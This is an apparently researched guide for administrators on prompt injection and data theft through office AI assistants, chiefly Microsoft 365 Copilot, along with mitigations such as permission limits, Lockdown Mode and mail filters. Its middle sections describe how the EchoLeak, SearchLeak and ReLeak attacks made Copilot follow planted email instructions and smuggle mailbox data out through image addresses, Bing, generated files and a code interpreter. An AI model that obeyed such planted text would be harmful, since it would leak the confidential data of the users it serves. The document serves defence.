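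The researchers also report that people agreed with the chatbot even when it was wrong, but the evidence for this is weak. Before the experiment, the chatbot had classed one of the emails, a dubious job offer, as legitimate. In the experiment, 88.6 per cent of the chatbot's users said they agreed with its answers about this email, yet 96.8 per cent correctly identified it as spam. Either the chatbot gave different answers this time, or people said they agreed with it and then ignored it.

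The experiment did not test indirect prompt injection, which could also influence the assistant's answer when an employee asks whether an email is safe. A separate filter that scans mail before the assistant reads it is better suited to automatic detection.

AI can also explain a danger that other software has found. In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025), 750 people used a simulated mailbox containing two phishing emails. Clicking a phishing link brought up a warning, with an explanation written by experts or by one of two language models. People continued to the site after 9.94 per cent of the expert-written warnings. When the models' warnings described the suspicious features, the rate was 9.39 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 14.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

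Cau and colleagues conclude that Claude's explanations protect people as well as the experts' do. The results are consistent with that, but groups of 150 are too small to rule out a modest difference. The researchers checked every text by hand because some other models they considered had invented details about the links. Every participant who clicked a phishing link saw a warning, so the experiment compared explanations but did not measure the benefit of the warning itself.

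A warning of this kind could help an employee who clicks a link in a false notice, if the software recognises the link as dangerous. It would not have helped in the Gemini case, where the notice gave a phone number. Like approval prompts, warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them. In Cau and colleagues' experiment, people more familiar with such warnings were more likely to click through them.

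### What training can still do

Click rates are hard to interpret because they depend so much on the email. NIST's material on phishing training includes examples ranging from 3.2 to 49.3 per cent. Click rates also don't measure how often employees report suspicious emails, which is useful too. The reporting rate, the share of recipients who tell the security team about an email, was 10.5 per cent in Fortra's benchmark.

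A security team needs only one person to report a phishing email, so even a low reporting rate can be enough. Suppose 20 people in a finance department receive the same email and each decides independently. At Walmart's rates of about 17 per cent for reporting and 7 per cent for clicking, the chance that at least one person reports it is about 97 per cent. The chance that at least one clicks is about 78 per cent, so the team needs to act quickly on the first report.

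Lain and colleagues tested this idea by adding a reporting button to the company's email program. They found that employees' reports detected phishing effectively and created little extra work. False notices in summaries may be harder to catch this way because Copilot only sometimes passed on the attacker's text, so perhaps only a few of 20 colleagues with the same email would see anything odd.

It is less clear whether training leads staff to report more phishing emails. Nobody measured this at UC San Diego Health. A study of about 4,000 employees at a financial technology firm, presented by Purdue University's security research centre (CERIAS, 2026), found significant differences in reporting after training. Earlier research on training has produced mixed results, so employers should measure their own reporting rate before and after a course.

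Interactive training also seems to help somewhat. At UC San Diego Health, people who completed an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click a phishing link later than people who were offered one but didn't complete it. At a click rate of 12 per cent, that would be a drop of a little over two percentage points. Completing a page of tips brought no such benefit, and each additional page completed was associated with an 18.5 per cent increase in the odds of clicking.

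Careful people may be more likely to finish an exercise. Ho and colleagues reply that, if so, employees who finished the page of tips should also have done better afterward, and they did not. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive exercise, so those who finished may have been unusually careful.

Practice can also change how people feel without changing their behaviour. Li and colleagues studied people working with compromised AI assistants. Over 90 per cent of those who recognised the risk said the experience had made them more cautious. But 75.3 per cent of participants had felt confident they could recognise AI risks, and only 2.7 per cent correctly identified the attack.

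The most promising approach may be to teach staff a fixed procedure, such as opening the account page from a bookmark, instead of teaching them to spot fakes. Because the procedure depends only on what a message asks for, staff don't have to judge how the message looks, which an attacker can change.

No trial appears to have compared the two approaches, so the case for a procedure rests mainly on this reasoning. Li and colleagues found that good warnings interrupt people and make checking easy, which offers some indirect support. A bookmark makes checking easy but doesn't interrupt an employee who forgets to use it. Managers can help by putting the procedure where employees do the work, such as on the form for changing a supplier's bank details.

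### A short course for people who use assistants

A course for assistant users could cover four things:

1. **Where the words come from.** The trainer shows an ordinary email next to a summary with a false security alert, so employees see that a stranger can influence what the assistant tells them.
2. **When to stop.** Employees practise picking out the requests and new details in a summary that should make them open the original email.
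3. **How to check.** Each employee opens their account page from a bookmark and finds a supplier's number in the company's records. They should do this during the course, in the programs they normally use.
4. **How to report.** Everyone sends one practice report to the right address. The trainer makes clear that employees should also report after they have clicked, and that nobody will punish them for it.

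The course should spend little time on spelling mistakes and clumsy greetings, and trainers should not tell employees that they are now good at detecting fraud. A few weeks after the course, the security team could send a harmless test message and record how many people report it and how soon the first report arrives.

Training also takes time. A 15-minute course for 1,000 employees uses 250 hours, which is reasonable for teaching a procedure but wasteful if people only click through slides. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money may gain more from technical protection, such as physical security keys for logging in or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. If an employee believes a false sign-in alert, a password manager could stop them from giving their password to a fake page. Administrators can provide these tools to everyone, including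 people who would forget the course.

Managers should keep other controls on payments and on what an assistant may do, even after staff complete a course. Some trained employees will still click, and a fraudster may need only one. Training also can't help when an assistant leaks data without any visible sign.

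## Data theft that needs no action by the employee: EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send company data to a stranger while the employee sees little or nothing unusual. EchoLeak and ReLeak are zero-click attacks, which work without the victim opening a message, clicking a link or approving anything. SearchLeak needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft has fixed all the flaws, and neither Microsoft nor the researchers have reported a real attack that used them.

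### EchoLeak: one email and an ordinary question

Aim Labs, then the research team of Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Aim Security published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

The attacker sent the employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved that email along with related company emails and files. An instruction in the attacker's email made Copilot select sensitive information from this material and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers fetch images automatically, so the information went to the attacker's server as soon as the answer appeared.

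Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attacker could have obtained the whole conversation with Copilot, any emails and files Copilot had fetched for it, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot could also leave the attacker's email out of its references, so an employee who checked every citation would have found only genuine sources.

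Ravia, who leads the research team, reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Customers can hardly check this themselves, because their employees would not have noticed a theft and so could not have reported it.

### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

*SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes an attack that began with a link to a real Microsoft website. The link could arrive by email, Teams or any other channel. One click opened Copilot's company search page and started a search that the attacker had written. Copilot looked through the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. When Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched that image, it passed the data to the attacker's server. The employee might briefly see Copilot working and then see an odd answer, but the data had already been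 sent by then.

The attacker could reach anything the employee could open, including calendar entries, meeting notes and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online file stores. In the demonstration, the stolen text was an email title containing a security code. Such codes often stay valid for several minutes, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out, so an attacker who acted quickly could have used one to get into another account.

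Microsoft fixed the SearchLeak flaw on its own servers before Varonis published, and The Next Web reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scored 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale because the attack needed a click. The flaw behind Permiso's false security alerts scored higher, at 7.1. An organisation that ranks flaws by score alone would have put SearchLeak below that one, although SearchLeak gave an attacker a more dependable way to steal data.

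Employees could in principle have refused to click. Varonis advises them to inspect links first, especially long ones to Microsoft services, and to report it if Copilot starts searching their email unasked. Reporting is useful but comes too late to save the data. Inspecting links is difficult because a real Microsoft address is what many people have learned to look for. Link-filtering software has the same difficulty, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). Some trained employees at UC San Diego Health still clicked on phishing links, and a genuine address would hardly make people more careful.

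The instruction came with the link, not in an email that Copilot read. Excluding external email from Copilot would therefore not have prevented SearchLeak.

### ReLeak: three more routes out

Cato Networks acquired Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 it disclosed three more zero-click attacks, in Simonovich (2026), *ReLeak*. All three began as EchoLeak had. An outsider's email sat unread in the mailbox, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot fetched the email and followed an instruction in it. The attacks differed in how the data then left:

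| Attack | What the employee did | What carried the data out | Date of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | An image in the answer | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link to a Microsoft website | An image in the answer, by way of Bing | By 15 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Asked Copilot a question | An image in the answer, by way of Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Asked Copilot a question | A Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that Copilot created | 11 November 2026 |
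| ReLeak, code | Asked Copilot a question | The code interpreter, in which Copilot runs short programs | 17 September 2026 |

The image route resembled SearchLeak's but needed no click. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, within ten weeks of the SearchLeak announcement. The findings showed that data could still leave through Bing.

In the file route, Copilot saved a document containing the stolen data, and Microsoft's background processing of that document sent the data out. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document, so closing Copilot would not have stopped it.

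The code interpreter is the most troubling of the three. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that programs running in it have no network access, yet Cato's researchers sent data from it straight to an outside server. This kind of isolation is a deterministic defence, but it failed because the software enforcing it was flawed. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

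*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. They also had no warning, and the file and image routes stayed open for at least 83 days after Microsoft learned of them.

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI tools, so it has an interest in saying this. Still, Microsoft's filters for planted instructions blocked none of the three attacks, and images carried data out in all three disclosures. Microsoft did close each route before anyone reported a real attack. It may find this harder in future, because criminals can use AI agents as Cato did, to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

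### Why careful reading would not have helped

None of the four reading habits would have stopped the zero-click attacks. The employee had no reason to open the attacker's email, because they had asked the assistant about something else and its answer need not mention the email. The attacks didn't need to show the employee an alert, link or phone number, so the employee had nothing to distrust and no reason to open an account page from a bookmark. Somebody has to notice something odd before they can report it to the security team, and if an employee did later find the strange email, the data would already have been stolen.

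Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak. The only exception is not to use Copilot at all.

Prevention therefore falls to the supplier, which can close the routes these attacks use, and to administrators, who decide what an assistant may reach and do. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends better filtering, stricter rules on which websites an answer may contact, and access controls that take account of where a text came from. Only Microsoft could build most of these into Copilot. But the paper also stresses least privilege, which customers can apply themselves by giving a program no more access than its task requires.

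Administrators often set access by account, so an assistant signed in as an employee has that employee's permissions to open files and send mail. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login may give access to a system but does not establish which actions somebody has authorised. The purchasing employee may need to search old contracts and write to suppliers, but that does not mean an assistant should be able to do both while it is reading a stranger's email.

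### Three permissions that are dangerous together

Simon Willison, the developer whose discussion of access rights the National Cyber Security Centre drew on, has a simple rule for deciding which permissions to separate. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data through an assistant that combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to external content, in which an attacker can place an instruction
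- a way to send data out.

When Aim Labs tested Copilot, it could search the employee's mail and files, read email from outside the company, and include images in its answers that the browser fetched from other servers.

The theft fails if any one of the three is missing, however easily the model can be manipulated. An assistant that reads no external content never receives the attacker's instruction, and one with no access to private data has nothing worth stealing. If the assistant has no way to send data out, it may still follow the instruction, but the data stay where they are. Administrators can apply the rule by checking a list of permissions, without having to judge how well a particular model resists attacks, which is difficult even for specialists.

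Willison has little faith in filters as a substitute, and regards one that catches 95 per cent of attacks as a failure. If each email independently had a 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 14 would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Data can leave a company in many ways that are easy to overlook because they don't look like sending. A web search is one example, since the text of the query goes outside the company. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a flaw of this kind in Notion, an application for shared notes and documents. An employee asked Notion's assistant to summarise a PDF, and the assistant put a confidential client list into a web search.

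Private data can be easy to overlook, because a chat may contain it even with no mailbox connected. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul, a researcher, had got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the tool it uses to read web pages. Claude had these details in its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic already restricted which pages the tool could open, and has since tightened the restriction.

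Meta published a broader version of the rule, *Agents Rule of Two*, on 31 October 2025. It advises developers to let an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should find another reliable check.

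Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes that send nothing out, such as deleting files or altering a supplier's record. This makes Meta's rule useful against unwanted actions as well as theft.

The rule also allows an agent to read external content and take actions as long as it has no private data. Willison objects in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that this combination can still cause harm. For example, an assistant with no access to confidential files could follow a stranger's instruction to cancel meeting-room bookings. Administrators are safer treating the rule as a minimum and separately assessing what damage each permitted action could do.

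Meta calls the rule a supplement to ordinary security. The rule does not prevent an assistant from writing an inaccurate summary, or an outsider from planting a false statement in one, and it can fail when a user approves a warning without reading it.

Some people at Anthropic think that resistant models have made the rule outdated. Willison reports that after Claude Code resisted every attack in the Trajectory Labs test, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like this to be true but wants more independent confirmation, and he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Limiting access is the better choice for office software, since ReLeak worked in the office assistant that many companies use.

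### Four office set-ups

Suppose the purchasing department is choosing between four versions of an assistant, each able to do more than the one before:

| Set-up | What could carry data out | Permission to remove | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only: summarises the email thread on the screen | Web images and links in the summary | Web images and live links in answers | Pictures, and one-click access to web pages |
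| Search: also answers questions from the whole mailbox and shared files | The same, but with far more data to take | The same. If the product has no such setting, access to external email | The same, or answers that draw on suppliers' emails |
| Research: also searches the live web | Search queries and the addresses of web pages | Live web access while company data is connected | Current prices and news in the same chat |
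| Agent: also sends messages | Emails, chat messages and invitations | Sending without approval | Automatic replies |

Even the summary-only version can combine all three parts. A long thread may contain an outsider's message and, further down, a confidential exchange between colleagues about the price they would accept. But the loss is limited to that thread, so this is the safest of the four versions. It also fits the National Cyber Security Centre's advice best, provided the thread holds only what the supplier has already seen.

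EchoLeak worked against the search version of the assistant. That version is useful mainly because employees can ask about anything without knowing where the answer is, but the same search can lead the assistant to read a single outside email together with the company's contracts. Willison thinks the route by which data leaves is usually the easiest part to remove, because an assistant that can't read private data or incoming mail loses most of its purpose. Employees would miss images in the assistant's answers much less than access to contracts.

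For research, an employee can use two separate chats instead of one with access to both the web and company data. For example, the employee first looks up the market price of steel in a chat with web access and no company data, then opens a new chat that can search the contracts but not the web. Meta permits a similar switch within one session if communication is turned off before private data is added. Notes copied from a web page may contain an attacker's instruction, and they can safely go into the second chat only because it cannot send anything out. Copying contract details back into the web chat would undo the separation.

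Meta's example of an agent is an assistant that reads, summarises and answers email, and Meta describes three ways to make it safer. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, it could run without real data, or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first two don't suit a purchasing department, which has to hear from new suppliers and would have no use for an assistant without real data. Under the third, the employee reads the draft and presses send, although people may not check carefully what they approve.

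Letting the agent send messages only to colleagues may not be enough to prevent data theft. In May 2026 Willison wrote about a flaw in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks. The agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain images from outside websites, and opening such a message could leak data to an attacker. A message to a colleague is safe only if the mail program doesn't load outside content when the colleague opens it.

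Each later set-up also has the weaknesses of the earlier ones. An employee who approves every outgoing message will not catch data that leaves through an image, so an administrator who adds an approval step for the agent still has to make the first three changes.

### What administrators can switch off

OpenAI combines many of these restrictions in a setting called Lockdown Mode. It introduced the setting on 13 February 2026 for ChatGPT's enterprise, education, healthcare and teacher plans, and began extending it to personal and small-business accounts in June, as OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. The restrictions are deterministic, so an attacker can't remove them by manipulating the model.

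The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what changes:

| Function | Why it matters | ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Queries and page addresses can carry data out | Uses only stored copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images in answers | Carried data out in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak | Fetches no images from the web and may show none in ordinary answers |
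| Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Contacts many websites | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Can act and send data | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, an editing window | Code can send data directly | Users cannot approve it |
| File downloads for data analysis | Require contact with outside servers | Off, but users can still upload files by hand |

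Lockdown Mode doesn't affect memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It also doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading planted instructions, so one in a supplier's PDF could still cause a wrong answer. OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't leave, because some risk remains from connected apps, unforeseen combinations of functions and undiscovered techniques.

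Connected apps are the part of Lockdown Mode that a company could most easily get wrong. On personal and small-business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and actions in apps when these conflict with its protections. In a company-managed workspace, it does not automatically turn off every app, so the administrator has to choose which apps to allow and which actions to allow within each one. A company could put its finance team in Lockdown Mode and still leave them with a mailbox connector that can send email.

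OpenAI grades these choices by risk, with no low-risk category. It advises against any use of apps the company does not trust. It also advises against letting a trusted app write or change anything if an attacker might see the result, which would rule out sending email to arbitrary addresses. Reading from a trusted app counts as medium risk, because the app can supply confidential data even if it can't send them anywhere. Writing also counts as medium risk if only trusted people can see the result, such as a note added to an internal project page.

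The administrator of a managed workspace creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people or groups to it. Other roles cannot override its restrictions, so they apply until the workspace owner removes the person from the role. On personal and small-business accounts, users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. They are most likely to do so when it interferes with a task, perhaps because the task involves an outsider's website and confidential files.

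Administrators of Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace can use the functions in the table as a checklist, although Microsoft and Google arrange their settings differently. ReLeak adds one more function, creating files in shared storage. For each function, administrators need to find out whether it can be switched off, whether the switch covers every app where employees can use the assistant, and whether employees can turn the function back on. The second check matters because Copilot behaved differently in Outlook and Teams in Permiso's tests. A setting such as Work IQ fails the third check because users control it themselves, so administrators can't rely on it.

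Connectors need to be reviewed as a group. A connector that reads the mailbox may be acceptable on its own, and so may another supplier's tool that opens web pages, but an employee who adds both to one assistant completes the dangerous combination. Willison warns that suppliers can't protect people who mix tools in this way. A company can prevent it by letting only administrators add connectors and having them check each new one against those the assistant already has.

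### Routes that no customer could close

Administrator settings help only where the supplier provides them. According to Ravia, the team knew of no setting that could have prevented EchoLeak, which leaked data from Copilot through the ordinary display of an answer.

A firewall on the company's network would not have helped much against two of the ReLeak routes either, because the data travelled to the attacker from Microsoft's servers when Bing fetched an image or Microsoft processed a file. The company's equipment would at most have recorded a connection to Bing, which is ordinary traffic in most offices.

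Customers can still limit what an attacker could steal by removing old access rights. This reduces the loss through every route, including those that nobody has found yet. The Next Web likewise suggests tighter access so that Copilot indexes less. Administrators have to work out who still needs access to what, but the change has almost no effect on employees if administrators remove only the rights that nobody needs.

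After an attack, security teams can use activity records to see what data may have been taken, although this does not recover it. OpenAI offers administrators on its enterprise and education plans records of activity in supported apps, and Varonis recommends that security teams look for suspicious links to Copilot's search page.

Before signing a contract, a company could also ask the supplier which functions the company can turn off, how quickly the supplier will report a serious flaw, and whether the supplier can tell from its own records if an attacker used the flaw against that company. EchoLeak and ReLeak make the last question the most important, because employees would have had nothing to report.

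### What the restrictions cost

These restrictions mostly mean lost function, and how much is lost varies greatly from job to job. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time users lose to Lockdown Mode. It says most people don't need the setting, which it launched with executives and security teams at prominent organisations in mind. Willison concludes from the same facts that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably protect against a determined attempt to steal data. Both can be right, because most employees will never be the target of such an attempt, though those who handle bids, salaries or legal disputes are more likely to be.

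Lockdown Mode makes little difference to an employee who mainly searches contracts and drafts letters. Someone who compares suppliers' current prices all day would lose much of the tool's value, because the assistant relies on stored copies of web pages that may be weeks old, and deep research is off. Jungco, in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*, suggests that organisations define when employees should use the setting, such as for confidential documents or regulated data. Assigning it by role is more dependable than asking employees to switch it on for each sensitive task, because they would first have to recognise that the task is sensitive.

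Taking away automatic sending need not add much work. As an illustration, an employee who takes 20 seconds to read and send each of 15 drafted replies a day would spend 25 minutes a week on them, and a careful employee would want to read most of those replies anyway. The change is much more disruptive for work that was supposed to run overnight or without anyone present. For that work, the company may have to give the agent less data instead.

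If restrictions stop a work assistant from opening web pages, an employee may paste a contract into a personal account that can open them. That is worse than the original risk because the company no longer controls any of the settings. Administrators can make this less tempting by offering a second assistant with full web access and no connection to company mail or files. Employees could use it for research and would have only one rule to remember, which is never to give it confidential material.

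## Keeping external and confidential email away from Copilot: Microsoft's controls

Limits on tools make it harder for data to leave, but Copilot still reads what strangers send and can search every file the employee can open. Microsoft also lets administrators restrict what Copilot reads. A filter can stop suspicious email before delivery, a rule can keep Copilot from reading any email from outside the company, and access rights and labels can protect the company's confidential material.

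### A filter that works before delivery

In July 2026 Microsoft added a check for prompt injection to Defender for Office 365, which scans a company's mail for spam and phishing. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, explains that Defender classes an email containing prompt injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it, so it reaches neither the employee nor Copilot. The check combines a language model with Defender's existing signals, according to O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026). It covers the whole message, including quoted and forwarded text.

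The filter is on by default and needs no configuration. Microsoft moved its general release from September to early October. The company needs Plan 2 of Defender for Office 365, which comes with Office 365 E5 and Microsoft 365 E5 and E7, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* explains. Microsoft 365 E3 has included Plan 1 since July, according to Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Updates & Release Notes*, but Plan 1 doesn't have this filter, so an administrator who sees "Defender for Office 365" in the list of licences should check which plan it is.

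Shared mailboxes, such as an invoices address that several employees read, need a separate check. Copilot can read any shared mailbox that the signed-in employee has access to. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros concludes that every shared mailbox that receives outside email should have a Plan 2 licence, and offers a script that finds these mailboxes from the past 90 days of mail. The article doesn't report a test of whether the filter skips an unlicensed mailbox. A company would be unwise to assume that it doesn't, because strangers can easily find an invoices address.

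The filter covers only incoming email. Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* points out that the filter doesn't make files, Teams messages or web pages safe for Copilot to use. Email that arrived before Microsoft introduced the filter hasn't passed through it. The filter is also probabilistic, and Microsoft's notice gives no figures for how many attacks the filter catches or how many genuine emails it stops.

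Defender might quarantine a genuine supplier's email by mistake, which can lose the company an order. By default, it deletes quarantined messages after 15 days, so someone in IT has to check the quarantine regularly, and employees should ask IT about an expected email that hasn't arrived. Releasing an email makes it available to Copilot again, so the administrator should first find out why Defender quarantined it.

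### A rule that excludes all outside email

The second control is based on an email's sender, regardless of its content. In Purview, Microsoft's data-protection service, administrators can create a DLP policy that stops Copilot from using any email from outside the company. Microsoft's documentation says the policy compares the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, with the domains the company has registered as its own. If the domain isn't on that list, Copilot won't search, summarise or cite the email, but the employee can still open it.

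An attacker can't get past this check by rewording an email, because the policy doesn't depend on the wording. If the policy works as documented, it would have kept Copilot from accessing the emails behind EchoLeak and ReLeak. According to Microsoft's product roadmap, it also covers agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio and publishes to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The control is off by default and still in preview. Microsoft first planned the general release for early 2027, but its *MC1301714* (2026), updated on 6 November, moves it to June 2027. Companies can use the preview now, though its behaviour may change before the general release.

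The policy also applies to old email. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot could no longer find an existing message from Google about payments. An employee who asks the same question before and after the policy takes effect can therefore get different answers. According to Microsoft's *MC1441773* (2026), Copilot displays a standard message that an organisational policy has restricted some content. An employee who sees this message should search the inbox by hand before concluding that a supplier never replied.

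### A firm of 200 people

A firm of 200 might apply the policy only to its eight finance staff and four executives, because fraudsters are most likely to target them. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros suggests doing this with an administrative unit, a defined subset of the firm's accounts, but according to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot policies don't support administrative units. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) shows that administrators can instead choose the users in the policy itself.

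Those 12 people can no longer ask Copilot to summarise the auditor's questions or find out when a supplier promised a refund. If the firm has a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 environment, Copilot excludes that company's email too, even if the two environments are formally linked. Microsoft's documentation lists no exception for trusted suppliers.

Suppose each person receives 25 outside emails a day and a summary saves 20 seconds on each. Each person covered by the policy then loses about 42 minutes a week, or just over eight hours for all 12. If the policy applied to the whole firm, staff would lose about 139 hours a week.

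The firm gets less protection than it might expect, because the policy depends on who is using Copilot and not on which data Copilot can reach. Copilot still reads outside email for the other 188 employees. If a sales assistant among them can open the finance folder, a stranger's email to that assistant could lead Copilot to the firm's accounts.

Some outside text can also still reach the 12 protected people:

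- **Email from a colleague's compromised account.** The address belongs to the firm, so Copilot treats the message as internal.
- **Forwarded email.** Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention it. Since the policy checks only the sender's domain, a supplier's email that a colleague forwards should count as internal. This could happen every day in a firm where purchasing forwards invoices to finance.
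- **Saved attachments.** The documentation doesn't mention these either. Copilot continues to use SharePoint and OneDrive, so it can probably read an outsider's attachment once somebody has saved it there.
- **Uploaded files.** DLP policies can't scan a file that an employee uploads to Copilot. Someone who saves a blocked email and uploads it for a summary has undone the protection for that email.

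Defender's filter helps with forwarded email because it scans the original on arrival, so a company with the right licence should use both controls. The Purview policy suits finance staff and executives, because one successful attack on them could do far more harm than the loss of a few hours a month. Most of the email that purchasing staff want summarised comes from outside the company, so limits on what the assistant can send suit them better than the policy.

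### Files that too many people can open

Access rights matter even to a company that uses both of the other controls. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who can open a library of board papers because of a project group added three years ago. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, Copilot summarizes those papers.

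The analyst could have opened the papers at any time, but would have had to know where to look. Copilot removes that obstacle because it searches everything the analyst can open and picks out what is relevant. Old permissions that did little harm for years can expose confidential data as soon as a company introduces an assistant. An attacker who manipulates the assistant can use those permissions too.

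A sensitivity label doesn't necessarily help. Bertram warns that a file can be marked "Highly Confidential" although no policy tells Copilot to treat it differently. Administrators have to add a restriction, and the options differ a good deal:

| Control | Effect on Copilot | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unneeded access to a file | Copilot can't use the file for those employees | Somebody has to find out who still needs it |
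| Restricted Content Discovery, a setting for SharePoint sites | Removes the whole site from Copilot's view | People who work on the site can't use Copilot to search it |
| DLP policy for labelled files and email | Copilot doesn't use the contents | The title can still appear among the sources of an answer |
| Label with encryption that forbids extracting text | Copilot can't process the contents anywhere | Employees can't copy text from the file |
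| Label setting that blocks content analysis | Copilot stops working on the file in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook | The file remains available to Copilot Chat and Teams, and employees lose text prediction |

Removing access is the best place to start because it protects against both careless colleagues and attackers, whichever assistant the company uses. The DLP policy is useful for files that people need to open but don't need Copilot to summarise. It requires an E5-level licence or an add-on, so a company with E3 and Copilot would have to pay more to use it.

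The DLP policy also has several gaps. Microsoft's documentation says it covers only email sent since 1 January 2025 and doesn't cover calendar invitations. A file's title can be revealing by itself, for example "Redundancies, spring 2027". The policy originally covered files only in SharePoint and OneDrive, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all locations, including an employee's own computer.

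The largest gap is unlabelled files. Microsoft plans a further control that would keep sensitive files and emails out of Copilot Cowork's answers, even if they have no label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives an estimated date of January 2027. Until then, a company that relies on labels has to make sure people apply them.

### Reviewing access before rollout

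Microsoft recommends giving people only the access their work requires, and trusting AI only with information the company could afford to expose. Few companies can review every file, but they can begin with those that would do the most damage:

1. The administrator lists the sites, folders and shared mailboxes that hold salaries, bids, board papers, legal disputes and bank details.
2. For each one, the administrator produces a list of everybody with access, including members of old project groups and anyone who can use a link open to the whole company.
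3. The person responsible for the files marks who still needs them. The administrator can't do this alone, because the list doesn't show whose job has changed.
4. The administrator removes the rest and adds labels and DLP policies where they are needed.
5. Somebody with an ordinary account in another department asks Copilot about salaries, the next board meeting and current bids. Any real answer points to a permission that the review missed.

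Reviewing 40 locations at half an hour each would take 20 hours, which is modest for a firm of 200 people. Companies should also remove employees' old access whenever they change department, or the problem will gradually return.

### When Copilot ignored a confidential label

In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, although companies had set data loss prevention (DLP) policies to prevent this. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In a 3 February advisory, Microsoft blamed an error in its code that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was still rolling out a fix on 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February.

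Microsoft told BBC News that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see" (McMahon, *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*). Users had written the emails themselves. A support site for NHS staff in England also carried Microsoft's notice, and the NHS said that no patient information had been exposed. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations were affected, but it classed the fault as an "advisory", which usually means a limited problem (Tom's Guide, *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*).

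The direct harm was therefore probably small. Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept. The access rights did hold, but the DLP policy failed to do what administrators had created it for. Companies had excluded these emails partly so that a manipulated assistant couldn't reach them, and during the fault such an assistant might have reached them.

An administrator who tested the policy only on a labelled message in the inbox would have seen it work. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros calls Sent Items an obvious place for Microsoft to have checked, and customers can test the policy there too.

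### Testing with planted documents

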